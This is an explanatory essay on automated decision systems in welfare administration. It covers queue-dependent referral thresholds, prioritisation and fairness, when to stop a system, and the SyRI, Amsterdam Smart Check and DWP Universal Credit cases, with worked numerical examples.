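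A thirteenth reviewer would not be enough, because the backlog would still grow by 20 cases a week. With 14 reviewers it would shrink by 40 a week, so clearing 2,080 cases would take a year. Reducing referrals to 7.2% would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it.

The agency might instead ask its reviewers to work faster. A reviewer who decides 60 cases in a 35-hour week has 35 minutes for each, and deciding all 800 would cut that by about three and a half minutes. If the hurry raised the reviewers' error rate from one in five to one in four, then on the earlier figures, the expected harm of reviewing an alert with a 0.71 probability of overpayment would rise from 1.36 to 1.58. Leaving the payment alone has an expected harm of 1.42, so the agency would do better not to review those alerts.

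### Thresholds that respond to the queue

Researchers have proposed several ways to use scarce reviewers. Reid and colleagues (2024) gave a system a fixed total number of consultations, and Alves and colleagues (2024) limited each expert's workload. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, cut the number of expert opinions needed to train a referral system to below 40% of the usual number without losing accuracy. This saves experts' time during training but doesn't shorten the queue of referred cases once the system is in use.

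A fixed budget doesn't distinguish between a quiet week and a busy one. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, therefore let the threshold for referral depend on how many cases are waiting. Their system refers a case if

c × (1 − h) > M(b)

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and h is the system's accuracy at that level of confidence. M(b) is the cost of adding another case when b are already waiting. It includes the price of the review and the additional waiting that the case will cause. As M(b) rises, the system refers only cases in which it is more likely to be wrong.

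The system also has to estimate its own accuracy, and it can check an answer only if an expert reviews it. If its early estimate is too high, it stops referring the cases that would have revealed its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues therefore start the system with a pessimistic estimate, so that it refers more cases until it has better evidence.

They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. Considering the queue made no difference when the experts could keep up, but it was essential to good results when cases accumulated. The model assumes that experts are always right, but benefits reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

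The idea still works when reviewers make mistakes. With a reviewer who is wrong one time in five, review was the best choice for probabilities of overpayment between 0.69 and 0.89. If each week of waiting adds a harm of 0.1, and another case makes the queue longer for three weeks, each review adds 0.3 more harm and the range shrinks to between 0.78 and 0.86. Cases near 0.83 are still reviewed because the choice between suspending and continuing is closest there, which makes review most valuable.

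If this rule is applied mechanically, a claimant at 0.72 keeps her money without a review, but a claimant at 0.88 now loses hers without one because the office is busy. An agency could let the queue raise only the lower limit, since a staff shortage is a reasonable ground for leaving people alone but a poor reason to act against them without hearing them.

A full queue raises a similar problem. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system can then no longer refer cases, so its own answer stands. In a benefits office, this would turn a decision meant for an official into a solely automated one, which may be unlawful. The office could instead withhold the decision, an option the model doesn't include.

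### Who waits when an agency ranks its cases

If the 12 reviewers take the most urgent cases first, the backlog will consist of the least urgent ones. Suppose the 800 weekly referrals consist of 300 urgent, 300 ordinary and 200 low-priority cases. The reviewers decide all the urgent and ordinary cases and have time for 120 of the low-priority ones. After 26 weeks, 2,080 low-priority cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 17 weeks. If two reviewers leave, the other ten will have no time for low-priority cases.

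*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically how strict ranking can produce large differences between social groups, even when officials treat everyone in a category alike. Suppose an agency ranks claimants by recorded hardship, but its records miss much of the hardship of people who speak little English. Only 10 of 100 such claimants might then be in the top category, compared with 50 of 100 fluent speakers.

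| Reviews available | Fluent speakers reviewed | Others reviewed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 1.4 |
| 60 | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 5 |
| 30 | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 5 |

The difference is 20 percentage points with either 130 or 30 reviews. But with 30, a fluent speaker is five times as likely as the others to get a review, and the others may well experience this as much more unequal. Moon and Guha prove that this ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink.

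They compare strict ranking with weighted shares, which reserve part of the budget for each category. If the agency reserves 180 of its 720 weekly reviews for low-priority cases, the backlog of those cases grows by only 20 a week, but the backlog of urgent and ordinary cases grows by 60, so the total still grows by 80. Weighted shares ensure that every category gets some reviews, but they make some people in urgent need wait.

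Moon and Guha's analysis is deliberately simple and doesn't measure how real claimants fare. To combine the two approaches, an agency could rank cases by urgency and move each one up as it ages. It would also have to check whether some groups consistently rank low because of what its records leave out.

### Preconditions for using a system at all

A queue that grows every week may mean that the agency can't support the system it has bought. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, set out four preconditions for replacing a human process with machine learning:

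1. The agency has the money, staff and computing power to build, test, maintain and oversee the system.
2. It can state its goal precisely enough for a mathematical formula, including how much of one value it would give up for another.
3. It has enough relevant data on repeated, similar cases.
4. The data fit the people the system will be used on, and the agency can update the system as circumstances change.

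An agency should not automate unless it can meet all four at least minimally. The agency with 12 reviewers falls short on the first, because overseeing a system includes deciding the cases it refers. DWP has plenty of data on carers' earnings, but it recorded many of the outcomes under guidance that misstated the law. HMRC's Child Benefit rollout had trouble with the fourth, because the pilot had covered a different period of travel.

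Meeting the preconditions makes automation plausible but doesn't justify it. Coglianese and Lai say the agency should then compare the system with its existing process on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency, effects on the people concerned and wider effects on society. The system needs to be better than the officials, not perfect. Coglianese and Lai emphasise that officials get tired, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs and decide similar cases differently.

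The comparison requires an agency to know its officials' error rate, and many agencies have never measured theirs. Agencies also have options besides the model and the existing process. DWP, for example, might prevent more overpayments by writing clearer letters about replacement care than by buying a better model, but comparing the model with the old letters would not show this.

### A limit for stopping

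A system that was good enough at launch may get worse, so an agency should decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using the system. Suppose the limit is 5%. Experienced staff reinvestigate a random sample of 200 decisions and find 12 errors, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The true rate could easily be above or below 5%, so the sample doesn't establish whether the system is within the limit.

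This will happen often with a sample of 200. The whole interval would be below 5% with 3 or fewer errors, and above 5% with 17 or more. With 4 to 16 errors, the sample would not show whether the error rate is above or below 5%.

A larger sample narrows the interval slowly. If the rate stays at 6%, a sample of 1,000 decisions gives an interval from 4.7% to 7.6%, which still includes the limit. Excluding the limit would take a sample of about 2,000. At 60 cases a week each, the 12 reviewers would need almost three weeks to check that many, and would decide no referred cases in the meantime.

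A cautious agency would therefore reduce the harm while it collects more evidence. It could require officials to obtain payslips before acting on any recommendation to suspend or recover, and keep using the system's favourable recommendations if the errors don't involve them. It should also read the 12 files. If nine concern carers who pay for replacement care, the agency can stop using the system for those carers at once and look for the fault.

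The agency should set a date for the final decision and decide in advance what happens if the answer is still unclear by then. One rule stops a system only when the whole interval is above the limit, which leaves the people affected to bear the risk while the answer is unclear. Another lets the system continue only when the whole interval is below the limit. The second rule is better where mistakes would be hard to reverse, as they would be at the top two of Canada's impact levels. The agency should also set the number of checks in advance, because a sound system tested every week will eventually fail a check by chance.

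### SyRI and the problem of checking

Monitoring is of little use if nobody outside the agency can verify it. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It linked files from different public bodies, and the law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. If the model flagged a person as a raised risk, an inspectorate could submit a "risk report" on them. Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them.

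The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies in existing records, while the claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning. The Hague District Court (2020) assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but could not verify the government's description because the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The government feared that if it disclosed them, people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

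The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, but the law did not require it to tell people they were the subject of a risk report. The authorities could keep a report for two years and notify the police or prosecutors on request. The court held that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. It did not decide whether SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

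The Hague District Court accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that need and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court described the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and said the legislation therefore had no binding effect.

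The claimants won without having to prove that SyRI flagged the wrong people. A court can therefore stop a government from using a secret model even if the model is accurate, because the secrecy prevents the court from checking its accuracy.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam was much more open. It listed Smart Check in the public register, consulted outside bodies and gave journalists the model's code. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding a larger share of applications with errors.

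The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age, but in an early test it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows why fairness was hard to define. The algorithm's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations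 evenly.

It then changed the weight given to each nationality group's cases in training. In tests, the gap in that measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the second measure grew substantially. In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The nationality bias also reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

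The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of that bias could have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% difference would mean 55 women and 45 men, which an unbiased model could easily produce. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to test it for about another year. But he accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and further testing would have affected real applicants.

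In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that the pilot had shown to be heavily biased. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

In March 2022, before any live test, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to stop Smart Check. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. That objection would have held even if the system had performed well.

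### What replaces a stopped system

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. The city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that stopping was a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

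An agency can't avoid responsibility for errors by handing the work back to people. If a system wrongly flags 4% of applicants and caseworkers wrongly flag 6%, stopping the system because 4% is too high would harm more people.

Smart Check, however, had not proved better than caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and half of the flags are wrong, so 35 people are investigated needlessly. A model that flags 100, again with half of them wrong, finds 15 more applications with real problems but also puts 15 more people through a needless investigation. The city had wanted to reduce such investigations, so the model had failed to meet the city's own goal.

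The stronger criticism is that Amsterdam had no plan to improve the process it returned to. It promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, suggested that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. An agency that stops a system should measure the replacement by the same standard, with the same random samples.

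The effect of stopping also depends on what the system did. When Australia ended Robodebt, fewer people received false debts. If an agency switches off a program that pays valid claims within a day, applicants may wait weeks for an official to decide. The agency might do better to stop only the program's refusals.

### The Universal Credit test

DWP is testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Researchers have warned that the model may disadvantage some claimants.

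The model selects claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks that someone is receiving the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that DWP is paying too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. In October an MP had asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the test, because a review is not a fraud investigation, although it may lead to one. The reply contained no figures for different groups.

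Being selected for review can be a burden even when a human makes the decision. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman says that repeated reviews of her claim destroyed her life and that DWP knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account shows why a selection system needs a limit on how often it can pick the same person, and a way for officials to exempt someone whom another review could endanger. It is only one person's account, though, and it doesn't show that an algorithm chose her.

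The new test should count the requests that the model flags and staff then approve, a number missing from DWP's figures for an older model. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP wrote that its older model, for Universal Credit advances, had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, directly saving less than £5 million over three years. Without the number of flagged requests that staff approved, nobody can calculate how often that model was wrong or how many people waited for an advance because of it.

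DWP could test the new model by reviewing 1,000 claims that the model selects and 1,000 drawn at random. If reviewers found errors in 300 of the first group and 200 of the second, the model would be better than random selection at finding errors, but 700 of the people it selected would still have gone through a review unnecessarily. The random group would also reveal errors that the model misses, including underpayments. Like Amsterdam, DWP would then have results that could justify stopping the system.
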